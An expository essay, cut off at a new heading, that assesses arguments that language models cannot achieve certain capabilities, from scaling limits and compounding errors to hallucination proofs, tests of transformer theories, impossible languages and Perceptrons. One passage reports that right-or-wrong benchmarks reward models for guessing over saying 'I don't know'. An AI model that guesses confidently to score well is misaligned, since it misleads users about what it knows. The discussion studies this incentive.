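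Coveney and Succi report that GPT-4.5, a very large model that relied on pretraining, made no substantial gains in mathematics and science, and they contrast it with models like o3 that developers had trained to reason. This is evidence that larger pretraining runs are a poor way to improve at mathematics, but not that LLMs can't improve by other means. Coveney and Succi restrict their argument to LLMs that haven't been trained to reason, although they doubt that agents built from LLMs will be exempt from it.

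The argument supports a limited version of the lack condition, namely that nobody can afford to cut the reducible loss to a tenth through training compute alone if the exponents don't change. It doesn't establish need, because scientific reliability may not require a loss that low. It also doesn't show that the slow fall in loss causes any particular scientific mistake.

### Errors that add up

Yann LeCun's best-known argument against LLMs is about long answers. An LLM is autoregressive, which means that it produces each token from the ones before it. LeCun supposes that every token has a probability *e* of leaving the set of correct answers, and that an answer which has left never returns. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

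*P(correct) = (1 − e)^n*

The same formula applies to the steps of a longer task. With an error rate of 1 per cent, a model completes 100 steps 37 per cent of the time and 1,000 steps 0.004 per cent of the time. Halving the error rate only doubles the number of steps the model has an even chance of completing, from about 69 to about 138. LeCun accepts that training can make *e* smaller, but thinks that only a model that isn't autoregressive can avoid the problem. According to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*, he was still telling audiences in September 2025 that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" and recommending his own alternative, JEPA.

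Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the argument's algebra is fine and that the dispute is over its assumptions that errors are independent and that nothing repairs them. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recalls that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman asked whether a model might instead correct itself and drift back towards the truth.

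The assumption that errors are independent matters a great deal even if the model never corrects an error. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of its tasks and errs on 2 per cent of steps in the other half. Its average error rate is 1 per cent, as before, but it completes 57 per cent of 100-step tasks and 50 per cent of 1,000-step tasks. For 1,000 steps, the formula is wrong by a factor of more than 10,000, because it applies the average error rate to every task, including the half on which the model makes no errors.

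Repairing errors matters even more. If the model, or the software around it, repairs 99 per cent of errors, the rate of lasting errors drops from 1 in 100 steps to 1 in 10,000, and the model completes a 1,000-step task 90 per cent of the time. At 100,000 steps, the success rate falls to 0.005 per cent. A second, independent check that repairs 99 per cent of the remaining errors brings it back to 90 per cent. Each further check allows tasks a hundred times as long at the same success rate, so the number of checks per step has to grow only with the logarithm of the task's length.

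The 2025 system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks worked on this principle, since it accepted each of the million or so moves only once that move was three votes ahead. If a model errs 1 per cent of the time, its errors are independent and all its wrong votes agree, which is the worst case, the wrong move wins by three votes with probability

*1 / (1 + (0.99/0.01)³)*

or about one in a million. At an error rate of 0.2 per cent, it is about one in 124 million, and the system would finish the whole puzzle without a mistake 99 per cent of the time. By LeCun's formula, a model with that error rate and no repairs would have an even chance of getting only 346 moves right.

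Voting can't correct an error that the model makes most of the time, as it does on the few hard moves in Pushkin and Abbé's Checker Jumping experiments. Correcting such an error takes a check that adds something new, such as running the code, searching further ahead, or using a different model.

LeCun also expects errors to multiply because a model trained only on correct text sees few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. After the first error, it is working from text unlike its training data, which makes a second error more likely. A forum reply, *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, objects that text unlike the training data need not be false or incoherent. The size of the effect also depends on the training method, since reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers and can reward it for noticing a mistake and going back. If the problem comes from a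 lack of examples of recovery, it applies to models trained without them, not to every model that produces one token at a time.

Majumdar proves a more careful version of the formula. If the chance of a fatal error at each step never falls below some ε, the probability of an acceptable answer of length *L* is at most exp(−ε*L*). But his measure of an answer's distance from the correct one never shrinks as the answer gets longer, which rules out by assumption a model that writes "that was wrong" and corrects itself. He separately notes that a perfect checker that resets the answer would slow the decline.

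He also claims to show that errors do more damage in poetry than in code, because each word of a poem depends on the whole, whereas code mostly depends on nearby lines. The idea is plausible, but his bounds don't establish it. His limit on the chance of success is multiplied by a factor for earlier errors, which shrinks as the answer gets longer. He proves that this factor shrinks at least exponentially for poetry, but for code he proves only that it shrinks no faster than exponentially. By his own account that is true of any task, so the factor could shrink just as fast for code.

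The compounding argument meets the need condition, since a long task requires either a very low error rate or some way of repairing errors. It gives only weak support for the claim that models lack both, because many current systems can repair errors, at least when a program or a second look can find them. Accumulated errors may well cause many failures on long tasks, and the 2026 error model for shuffled Tower of Hanoi puzzles is consistent with this. LeCun's conclusion is harder to reject where nobody can check the intermediate steps, as in much long-range planning.

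### Why every program must be wrong somewhere

Other sceptics claim to have proved that language models will always hallucinate, that is, state plausible falsehoods. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses a diagonal argument, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. The paper first defines a "ground truth" function *f*, which assigns one correct answer to every possible question. A model hallucinates if any of its answers differs from *f*'s.

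Suppose that someone lists all the models in some class as *h₀*, *h₁*, *h₂* and so on, and all the possible questions as *s₀*, *s₁*, *s₂* and so on. If the answers are numbers, the start of the table might look like this:

| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₀ | **4** | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| h₁ | 2 | **7** | 5 | 3 |
| h₂ | 5 | 0 | **1** | 6 |
| h₃ | 9 | 7 | 5 | **8** |
| f | 5 | 8 | 2 | 9 |

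The correct answer to each question, given by *f*, is the number on the diagonal plus 1. Model *h₀* answers *s₁* correctly and *h₂* answers *s₀* correctly, but each model gets its own question on the diagonal wrong. Since the list includes every model in the class, no model in the class agrees with *f* everywhere. A program can still compute *f* by running the model matched to the question and adding 1 to its answer.

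A small change to *f* makes every model wrong infinitely often. Let *f*(*sᵢ*) be a number that differs from the answers that models *h₀* to *hᵢ* give to *sᵢ*. Model *h₂₀* is then wrong about *s₂₀* and every later question. Xu and colleagues also show that for any single program, however its developers trained it, some *f* makes it wrong infinitely often.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) repeats the argument for models that choose between two answers. Its printed proof that each model fails infinitely often has a slip, because the formula for choosing which model to contradict selects each one only once. This is easy to fix by going through the models in the order 0, then 0, 1, then 0, 1, 2, and so on, so that each is contradicted infinitely often.

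Another proof uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly for all programs. If an LLM were wrong in only finitely many cases, a program could look up the right answers to those cases in a table and use the LLM for the rest. That program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the LLM must be wrong in infinitely many cases.

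These proofs fully meet the lack condition, since they don't depend on a model's weights, size or training data. But they don't depend on its architecture either, so they apply equally to a pocket calculator, Marcus's neurosymbolic systems and anything LeCun might build that runs on a computer. Xu and colleagues infer that LLMs without outside aids should not make safety-critical decisions automatically. That may be good advice, but the theorem also covers an aircraft's autopilot, a program that already makes such decisions.

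The need condition fails for nearly every task people care about, because those tasks don't require a system that can reproduce every computable function, including one defined by adding 1 to the system's own answers. The proofs also don't explain why a chatbot gets a birthday wrong. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computational reach, which include most of the problems users complain about.

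The proofs also don't show how often errors occur. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that an infinite set of questions can have a very small total probability. Suppose that users ask *s₀* half the time, *s₁* a quarter of the time, *s₂* an eighth, and so on. Model *h₂₀* is wrong about infinitely many questions, but users ask one of them only about one time in a million.

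Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero, even when the diagonal theorem holds. Their proof does not show that anyone could collect enough data, but it does show that a high rate of hallucination must be due to the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument.

### Guessing and abstaining

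A different proof does concern error rates. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, study base models, which have had only pretraining, and relate writing true statements to recognising them. A model assigns a probability to every statement, so people can use it as a classifier by calling a statement valid if its probability is above a certain level. If the data don't allow any classifier to separate true statements from false ones, the model will also produce false ones. In its basic form, the result is

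*err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ*

where *err* is the share of the model's outputs that are false, and *err_iiv* is the classifier's error rate on an even mixture of valid statements and random false ones ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?"). |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and false statements. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain is right on about 70 per cent of those days, and pretraining pushes a model towards calibration of this kind.

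Birthdays are a clear example, because no pattern connects a name to a date. If the data contained no information about anyone's birthday, a classifier could do no better than chance. *err_iiv* would then be one half, and with 364 wrong dates for each right one, nearly all the model's answers would be false. In real data, some birthdays appear many times and others only once. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. They use the facts that appear once to estimate how many are missing from the data, an idea that goes back to Turing.

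The full theorem subtracts correction terms from that 20 per cent. Before counting any miscalibration, they come to about 12 percentage points for a million training examples and 2 points for 100 million. The bound holds for any architecture, and enlarging the network doesn't help, because the missing dates are not in the data. More text helps only to the extent that it repeats the rare facts instead of adding new ones.

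A model can avoid all these errors by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only questions it can handle with a question-and-answer database or a calculator, and declines the rest. This system would badly fail the calibration condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Xu and colleagues also concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates.

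A claim that models cannot avoid hallucinating therefore needs two thresholds, one for the share of questions the model must answer and one for the share of its answers that may be wrong. If the model must answer everything, no system with the same data can meet a strict limit on errors, and neither can a person who has read the same text. If the model may abstain, it must be able to tell when it is likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that models have some of this ability. For example, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, and less so afterwards.

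"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the persistence of hallucinations after post-training largely to tests. Nine of the ten popular tests it examines mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so developers who train for high scores also train models to guess.

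Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence level *t*. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that is right with probability *p* expects

*p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)*

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the paper misprints this as 2). A model that is 80 per cent sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70 per cent sure loses 0.2. The proposal would remove a reason to guess, but it can't give a model an accurate sense of its own confidence.

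This theory does well on all three conditions for base models. Perfect accuracy on arbitrary facts requires information that the training data lack, and this missing information explains the errors on rare facts. But a model is no longer in this class once developers train it to abstain or give it documents that contain the answer.

### Reliability ceilings

Majumdar generalises this idea of missing information to every task. He calls the input to a task *X* and the reference output *Y*. The entropy *H*(*Y*) is the number of bits needed on average to specify the output, and the mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the number of those bits that the input supplies. The reliability ceiling is

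*R\* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)*

No model can exceed it, because processing an input can't add information about the output that the input didn't contain. Majumdar divides the remaining gap in two:

*1 − R\* = δ_r + δ_u*

The first part, δ_r, is the share of the output that depends on facts the model could have been given. The second, δ_u, is the share that depends on matters with no fixed answer, such as taste.

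Suppose a manager wants a press release that has eight equally likely versions, so the output has 3 bits of entropy. The request determines one bit, the company's style guide would determine another, and the third depends on the manager's mood. The ceiling is one third with the request alone. Giving the model the style guide raises it to two thirds, the most possible.

For formal proofs, arithmetic and fully specified code, both parts of the gap are zero, so the argument gives no reason to expect lasting errors in mathematics or programming, where many incapacity claims have been made. For factual questions and medical diagnosis, Majumdar thinks only the closable part is above zero, so documents or further tests could in principle remove it. Creative writing and open-ended advice have a permanent floor. The floor also applies to people, since a human writer with the same request and style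 guide would know no more about the manager's mood.

Whether the floor measures unreliability is also debatable. *R\** describes how well a model can predict one reference output, but a poem can be excellent without matching the one someone else wrote. Majumdar recognises this for code and treats all programs that pass the same tests as equivalent. If a reader would be happy with any of a thousand poems, the same treatment would remove much of the floor for poetry.

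As evidence, he compares the best scores on different kinds of tests. He treats a test as saturated when the top five models score almost the same. Most of the writing tests in his comparison are saturated well below full marks, while the saturated mathematics tests have nearly perfect top scores. This fits his theory, but the scores could also cluster because the leading models learn from similar data, or because the judges disagree about what good writing is.

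## How theories of incapacity are tested

Test scores that fit a theory, like the ones Majumdar cites, often have several other explanations. The people who propose theories of incapacity have usually seen the failures first, so it is no surprise that their theories account for them. Researchers can do at least six things to find out whether a theory is better than its rivals:

1. Apply it to tasks that played no part in building it. A theory that someone designed to explain bad multiplication gets little credit for predicting bad multiplication.
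2. Choose tasks on which rival theories disagree. If they all predict failure, a failure doesn't favour any of them.
3. Follow the gap across a series of models that differ only in size. If the class lacks X at every scale, the gap should stay open.
4. Supply the missing element, change nothing else, and see whether the gap closes.
5. Check that the failure has the predicted cause.
6. Publish a forecast with a date on it before anyone knows the result, perhaps as a public bet.

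Passing one test rarely gives a theory much support. Suppose one theory gives a 95 per cent chance that models will fail a new task, and a rival gives 50 per cent. If the models fail, the odds in favour of the first theory rise by a factor of 1.9. If they succeed, the odds fall to a tenth of what they were, and the theory needs four correct predictions of the same kind to make up for the wrong one.

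### Seven theories and 19 tasks

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) ran the first two tests on seven theories, all of which concern a single forward pass without a chain of thought. For each of 19 tasks, they worked out whether each theory implied that the task was easy or hard for a transformer, and wrote new proofs where nobody had yet derived an answer. For most of the theories, "easy" means roughly that one network of fixed size could do the task on inputs of any length.

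The tasks include parity, majority, looking up the symbol at a given position, adding binary numbers, matching brackets, and finding a path through a set of links. The group ran three experiments on them:

- They trained a transformer with four layers from scratch on each task, with input sizes from 8 to 256 and up to 65,536 examples.
- They trained networks on sizes up to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256, to measure length generalization. They tried three sizes of network and nine ways of encoding each token's position, which makes 27 combinations.
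- They gave the tasks to five pretrained models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched off and three solved examples in the prompt. The largest input size was 128.

A task counted as easy if at least one run or model still scored 90 per cent at the largest size, on a scale where guessing scores zero. On yes-or-no questions, that means getting 95 per cent right. The table shows how many outcomes each theory predicted correctly. The second experiment leaves out three lookup tasks, and the third leaves out two tasks that a model can learn only from many examples.

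| Theory | How it describes a transformer | Tasks labelled hard | Trained from scratch | Longer inputs | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each attention head picks out exactly one token | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC0 | A constant-depth circuit without threshold gates | 6 of 19 | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC0 | A constant-depth circuit with threshold gates | 2 of 19 | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
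| C-RASP | A program that counts earlier tokens of a given kind | 12 of 19 | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| MPC | Many small machines that exchange messages for a few rounds | 2 of 19 | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO | A narrow channel from earlier tokens to later ones | 6 of 19 | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | A network that rarely learns functions in which every bit matters | 1 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
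| Always guess "hard" | (no theory) | all | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

The last row is calculated from the paper's table of results and is not a theory anyone has proposed. The counts of "hard" labels and the smaller totals for Sensitivity, which covers only yes-or-no questions about strings of bits, are also calculated from that table.

The most informative tasks were those for which the theories made different predictions. Star-free, AC0 and BAPO classify majority as hard because they assume that attention can select only a few tokens and so can't take a whole string into account. The small transformers learned majority, and those trained on strings of up to 32 bits could still do it with 256. Real attention takes a weighted average over many tokens, which these three theories leave out.

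C-RASP includes this kind of averaging but not attention that depends on content. It is therefore the only theory under which "1-hop induction" should be hard. In this task, the network finds the previous occurrence of the last symbol and gives the symbol that came next. For the sequence b, a, d, c, a, the answer is d. Small transformers learned this task, and 5 of the 27 combinations still solved it on the longest inputs. Altabaa and colleagues also prove that, for one family of content-based lookup tasks with a size parameter *m*, a C-RASP program has to grow at least in proportion to 2^*m*/*m*, whereas a single attention head needs a width proportional only to *m*.

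C-RASP's best prediction was about strings with one type of bracket and unlimited nesting. A program can check such strings by counting, so C-RASP classifies the task as easy, while Star-free, AC0 and BAPO classify it as hard. In the second experiment, one run out of 135 learned a solution that worked on the longest strings. This shows that a small transformer can do the task, but success was too rare to call the task easy.

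### Why "hard" was the safer prediction

In the first experiment, 34 of the 40 "hard" labels were right (85 per cent), compared with 47 of the 83 "easy" ones (57 per cent), again by a count from the paper's table. Part of the difference is because 11 of the 19 tasks turned out to be hard, so a random "hard" label would have been right about 58 per cent of the time and a random "easy" one about 42 per cent.

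In most of these theories, calling a task "easy" means that the network can express a solution, not that it can learn one, and sometimes it means only that no proof rules success out. A prediction of "hard" comes true if the network fails for any reason.

Parity is the clearest case of a prediction that came true, but apparently for the wrong reason. Star-free, AC0 and C-RASP classify parity as hard because no model of the kind they describe can compute it at every length. The small transformers failed even on strings of eight bits. With the largest training set, they got only 50 to 59 per cent right even on examples from their training data. There are only 256 eight-bit strings, and each appeared about 2,000 times in every run. A network of this size could easily store 256 answers, so the obstacle must be in the training and not in what the network could compute.

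Altabaa and colleagues suspect that Sensitivity comes closest to the true cause, since it is the only one of the seven theories that deals with training. But Hahn and Rofin's proof applies to long strings, and transformers can learn parity on short ones, so the failure at eight bits may be partly due to the training settings, including the limit of 2,048 steps per run.

The group also came close to running the fourth test, on a task called Edge Existence. The network is given a list of links between named points and must determine whether a particular link is on the list. The small transformers could not learn this when the training data marked only the final answer. When the data also marked, for each link, whether it was the one in the question, they solved the task at every size except 128, where the best run reached 87 per cent. They had evidently lacked feedback rather than the ability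 to represent a solution. However, the new version also put the question before the list, so the experiment changed two things at once, and the network now had the question while it processed each link.

### Comparing the theories with a constant guess

Guessing "hard" every time would have done better than TC0 and MPC in the first experiment. In the second, of the theories that cover all the tasks, only C-RASP does better than this guess. In the third, the guess is right 15 times out of 17, and no theory does better. The agreement counts for pretrained models are therefore no evidence that any of these theories explains what LLMs can do in one pass.

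C-RASP's 16 matches in the first experiment are more impressive. Assigning its 12 "hard" labels to the 19 tasks at random would produce about ten matches on average, and 16 or more less than 1 per cent of the time. This calculation slightly overstates the evidence for C-RASP, because it treats the tasks as independent when several are variants of one another.

The constant guess also benefits from hindsight, since nobody knew beforehand that most tasks would turn out hard. Many of the tasks classed as hard might not be with a larger budget. Accuracy on binary addition and on a task that combines two or three lookups was still improving with more training data. However, the rule that a single good run is enough makes some tasks look easier than they are. Parity over a few hidden positions counts as easy, even though at most one run in 25 succeeded at each size from 64 upwards.

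The performance of small transformers predicted that of LLMs poorly. The small networks learned majority and how to look up a symbol by its position, but LLMs had trouble with both once the inputs got long. LLMs did well at Edge Existence, which the small networks could not learn without extra feedback. The theories describe only the architecture, while an LLM's performance also depends on how it splits text into tokens and on its training data.

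In an appendix, the group repeated the third experiment on GPT-5 with its reasoning switched on. GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to the largest size, including parity and both versions of the path-finding problem, which is hard according to every theory that covers it. The exceptions were bracket matching, binary addition, and checking whether three given bits are all 1s. Guessing "hard" for every task would now be right for only about five of the 17.

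Even the remaining failures may be weak evidence about what the model can compute. The bracket task asked for every legal next token after every part of the string, and the group thinks this format caused most of the trouble. In binary addition, the model ran out of tokens on between 3 and 25 per cent of answers, depending on the format, though excluding those answers would not have changed any grade. The failure with three bits is odd because GPT-5 could find the parity of three given bits, which takes the same lookups.

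None of this contradicts the theories, since they don't cover chain of thought. But it means a sceptic can't use the 15 "hard" results as evidence about GPT-5 as people normally use it. The study also doesn't show how any gap changes with model size, because the first experiment used one size of network and the five pretrained models differ in much more than size.

### Possible and impossible languages

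A dispute in linguistics has gone through more of the six tests. In 2023 the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in *The New York Times* that LLMs "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". Applied to language, this means that an LLM would learn English no more readily than a language that no child could learn. Such a language might always put the word for "not" third in a sentence, since many linguists think that people learn rules about phrases, not rules that count words. Chomsky has said elsewhere that this inability "can't be modified".

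The claim is that models lack a difficulty that people have, and so learn an impossible language as well as a natural one. Researchers test this by comparing how well a model learns each kind of language. It is an unusual claim of incapacity because a model's success at learning the impossible language counts as evidence for it.

The claim is also hard to state precisely because linguists disagree on which languages are impossible. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) notes that experiments on people use very limited artificial languages, and that exposing children only to an impossible language would be deeply unethical.

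In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) ran the first large experiment on the claim. They made about a dozen impossible languages by altering the sentences of an English corpus meant to resemble what a child hears. Some languages shuffle the words, either randomly for each sentence or in one fixed order for all sentences of the same length. Others reverse all or part of each sentence. In a third group, the ending that marks a verb as singular or plural comes four words or four tokens after the verb, as in "She feed the hungry old cat -s".

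The researchers trained GPT-2 small from scratch on each language five times, with different random starting points. They measured perplexity, which is another way of expressing the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The random shuffle had the highest perplexity, followed by the fixed shuffles, and unaltered English always had the lowest in its group of languages. The differences were small for reversed sentences and late verb endings.

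The random shuffle is weak evidence against Chomsky, because any learner would find it hard to predict. Ten different tokens can appear in about 3.6 million orders, so shuffling them adds up to 21.8 bits of unpredictable information. The other alterations are reversible, so they keep all the information in the original sentence, and a perfect predictor would do as well on them as on English. If a model does worse on a reversible language, the difference comes from the way the model learns. GPT-2 did do worse on the fixed shuffles, which refutes the claim that LLMs learn every impossible language as well as a natural one.

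Kallini and colleagues' study doesn't show that GPT-2 has the same difficulties as people. They separately examined the languages whose rules count words, which are closest to what linguists had in mind as impossible languages. The model predicted verb endings better when they came straight after the verb, as in English, than when they came four words later. Hunter objects in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones* (2024) that these two languages differ in distance as well as in counting. The model's predictions may be worse only because the ending is further from the verb. A fairer comparison would replace the English-like language with one that puts the ending after the whole object phrase, however long. Both languages would then separate the ending from the verb, but only one would require counting.

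In another experiment, Kallini and colleagues took the numbers that a model computed for a sentence with a plural subject, put them into its processing of the same sentence with a singular subject, and noted when this switched the verb ending. In all three languages, the information about the subject took a similar route through the network. The model that learned the English-like rule reached this solution before the others did. GPT-2 can therefore learn rules that count words, and it handles them in much the same way as ordinary rules, which is partly what Chomsky's side would expect.

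### A challenge to the measure

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, question whether probabilities can reveal a model's grammatical knowledge. They took 50 ordinary sentences, such as one in which John craves a glass of cold water, and changed the last two words. "Water cold" breaks the grammar, "cold tears" is grammatical but strange, and "cold laptops" makes no sense. If low probability were a sign of bad grammar, the models should have given "water cold" the lowest probability.

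All eight models assigned the ungrammatical version a lower probability than one with a harmless change, such as "cold beer", but they assigned the nonsensical version a lower probability still. The strange version was about as probable as the ungrammatical one in seven models and less probable in the eighth. A researcher who sees only that a sentence has a low probability therefore can't tell whether bad grammar is the cause.

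This is a good objection to treating a sentence's probability as a grammar test. It is weaker against the first experiment by Kallini and colleagues, where every language consists of the same sentences in a different form, so strange meanings are equally common in all of them. Leivada and colleagues think Chomsky's claim needs qualifying, since the models clearly distinguish some patterns from others.

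Results from other languages count more strongly against the view that LLMs share human preferences. *Anything Goes?* (2025) finds that the way models learn does not separate real languages as a group from impossible ones. Leivada and colleagues mention an impossible version of Italian that had a lower perplexity than Italian itself. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) extends Kallini and colleagues' method to more languages and alterations, and reports that models learned the impossible versions about as well as the originals and in some cases better.

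Results conflict even for English. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) began with the hypothesis that GPT-2 small would reach the same loss on natural and impossible languages. Instead, the final loss was 0.83 for natural English and 1.81 for a reversed version. But each figure comes from a single run, and Kallini and colleagues had found reversed English almost as easy to learn as normal English. The discrepancy between the studies probably has more to do with how each group built the language or trained the model than with GPT-2 itself.

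Both sides made their claims too absolute. A single reversible language that is consistently harder for LLMs to learn refutes Chomsky's claim, and a single impossible language that they learn easily counts against the view that they struggle with such languages as humans do. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) concludes from such successes that LLMs are not an adequate model of how people learn language. That conclusion could hold even if Chomsky's claim is false.

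### What happens with larger models

Most of these experiments used GPT-2 small, which has a little over 100 million parameters. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, repeated the comparison with models of up to 14 billion. The table gives the increase in perplexity, in per cent, from the matching version of English to each impossible language:

| Impossible language | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 1B | Llama 3.2, 3B | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B | Qwen2.5, 14B |
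|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random order for each sentence | 83.9 | 88.2 | 91.8 | 33.6 | 39.4 | 39.3 |
| One fixed order for each sentence length | 58.3 | 39.3 | 36.6 | 21.8 | 22.5 | 17.0 |
| Every second token first, then the rest | 30.3 | 17.0 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 12.1 | 10.1 |
| Reversed from a marked point | 9.9 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| Verb ending four words late | 32.9 | 14.5 | 13.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

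The differences mostly shrink as the models get larger, except for the random shuffle. Jia and colleagues conclude that large models rely on meaning rather than grammar and can therefore master an impossible language as long as its sentences keep their meaning. If that were true of language learning in general, Chomsky's claim would have been wrong for GPT-2 but nearly right for its successors.

But the larger models had already learned English. Llama 3.2 had trained on about 9 trillion tokens and Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion, much of it English, before the group fine-tuned them on altered versions of a corpus of roughly 10 million words. The experiment therefore tests how quickly a model that knows English can adapt to rearranged English. An adult who reads English can learn to read it backwards, but that doesn't show that a child could acquire backwards English as a first language. Jia and colleagues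 do not say how they trained their own GPT-2, so even the first column may not be comparable with the others.

The jump from GPT-2 to the other models also reflects more than size. Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters has a perplexity of 2.71 on ordinary English, while Llama 3.2 with 3 billion has 4.40. Size can't explain the smaller model's lower score, so the cause must be the training data, how the models split text into tokens, or the set-up of the experiment. The fairest comparison of sizes is within Qwen2.5, where the amount of training data stays the same. There, the difference for fixed shuffles barely changes between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and falls only at 14 billion.

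The pattern in the table also has a simpler explanation than a shift from grammar to meaning. Reversible languages are no harder than English for a perfect predictor, so their differences from English should shrink as any learner gets closer to perfect. With the random shuffle, the part that can't be predicted makes up a larger share of the remaining error as a model gets better at everything else, so the percentage difference grows. Jia and colleagues' measure of how much meaning a language preserves puts fixed shuffles and late verb endings at the same level, so it doesn't explain why the largest model does 17 per cent worse with fixed shuffles but only about 1 per cent worse with late verb endings.

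For very large models, measuring how much text a model needs to learn a language would be more useful than measuring its final performance. Researchers could train transformers of five sizes from scratch on English, on several reversible rearrangements of it, and on Hunter's missing comparison. They could count how many words each model needs to reach the same perplexity on each language. If the impossible languages still took more text at every size, Chomsky's claim would fail for large models as well as small ones. If the extra text needed shrank to zero as the models grew, he would be right about the large ones. Both sides could publish their forecasts before the training starts.

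Testing his remark that the property "can't be modified" requires a different experiment. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* proposes to keep adjusting the architecture until models better separate possible from impossible languages. That would be the fourth test, with human-like difficulty in learning impossible languages as the missing element. A single design that learned natural languages well but had trouble with impossible ones would show that developers can modify the property, regardless of how today's LLMs perform.

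## How earlier claims of incapacity fared

Researchers have tested few theories of incapacity with experiments like those on impossible languages. More often, someone claims that models can't do a task, developers keep building models, and people argue afterwards about who was right. The oldest famous case is unusual because the claim came with proofs.

### Perceptrons

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, introduced the perceptron in 1958 as a machine that could learn to classify images. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two AI researchers at MIT, analysed it in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). In their definition, a set of detectors each look at some of the points in a black-and-white image, and the machine answers yes if

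*w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + … > θ*

Each φ is the output of one detector, 0 or 1, each *w* is the weight the machine gives that detector, and θ is a threshold. Training changes the weights but not the detectors.

The best-known theorem in the book is about parity, here the question of whether the number of black points is odd. For an image of *n* points, a perceptron can answer correctly every time only if at least one detector looks at all *n* of them. The proof is short:

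1. Suppose that no detector looks at more than *k* points. Each detector is then equivalent to a weighted sum of simpler ones, which check whether every point in some set of at most *k* points is black.
2. Rearranging the points doesn't change the parity. If we average the weights over all possible rearrangements, the perceptron still gives the right answers, and all the simple detectors for sets of the same size now have the same weight.
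3. If *m* points are black, the number of sets of *j* black points is *m*(*m* − 1)…(*m* − *j* + 1)/*j*!, a polynomial in *m* of degree *j*. The weighted sum is therefore a polynomial in *m* of degree at most *k*.
4. The sum has to be above the threshold when *m* is odd and not when *m* is even, so it crosses the threshold *n* times as *m* goes from 0 to *n*. A polynomial of degree *k* can do this at most *k* times, so *k* must be at least *n*.

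Minsky and Papert also proved that a perceptron needs larger and larger detectors to tell whether a figure is connected as the image grows. These theorems fully meet the need and lack conditions for perceptrons with small detectors, because the tasks require larger detectors than those perceptrons have.

The proofs in *Perceptrons* don't cover networks with a hidden layer of units that each take the whole image as input. Such a network can compute whether the number of black points is odd. The first hidden unit switches on if at least one point is black, the second if at least two are, and so on. An output unit that gives them the weights 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on gets a sum of 1 when the number is odd and 0 when it is even. In 1969, however, nobody had a good way to train hidden layers. Minsky and Papert's intuitive judgment was that adding layers would be sterile, and they called for research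 to confirm or reject it. Many readers took the book to show that neural networks in general were a dead end. Research on them shrank in the 1970s, though historians disagree about how much the book contributed to the decline.

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a way of working out how to adjust the weights in every layer. Small networks with a hidden layer then learned parity on short strings, which perceptrons with small detectors could not have done at any scale. Minsky and Papert's theorems about perceptrons remain true, because the new networks belonged to a different class. In a 1988 edition of their book, Minsky and Papert replied that success on toy problems was little evidence of success on large ones. Their doubt was reasonable at the time, but unlike their earlier claims about perceptrons, it was not proven.

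### GPT-2, GPT-3 and a missing model of the world

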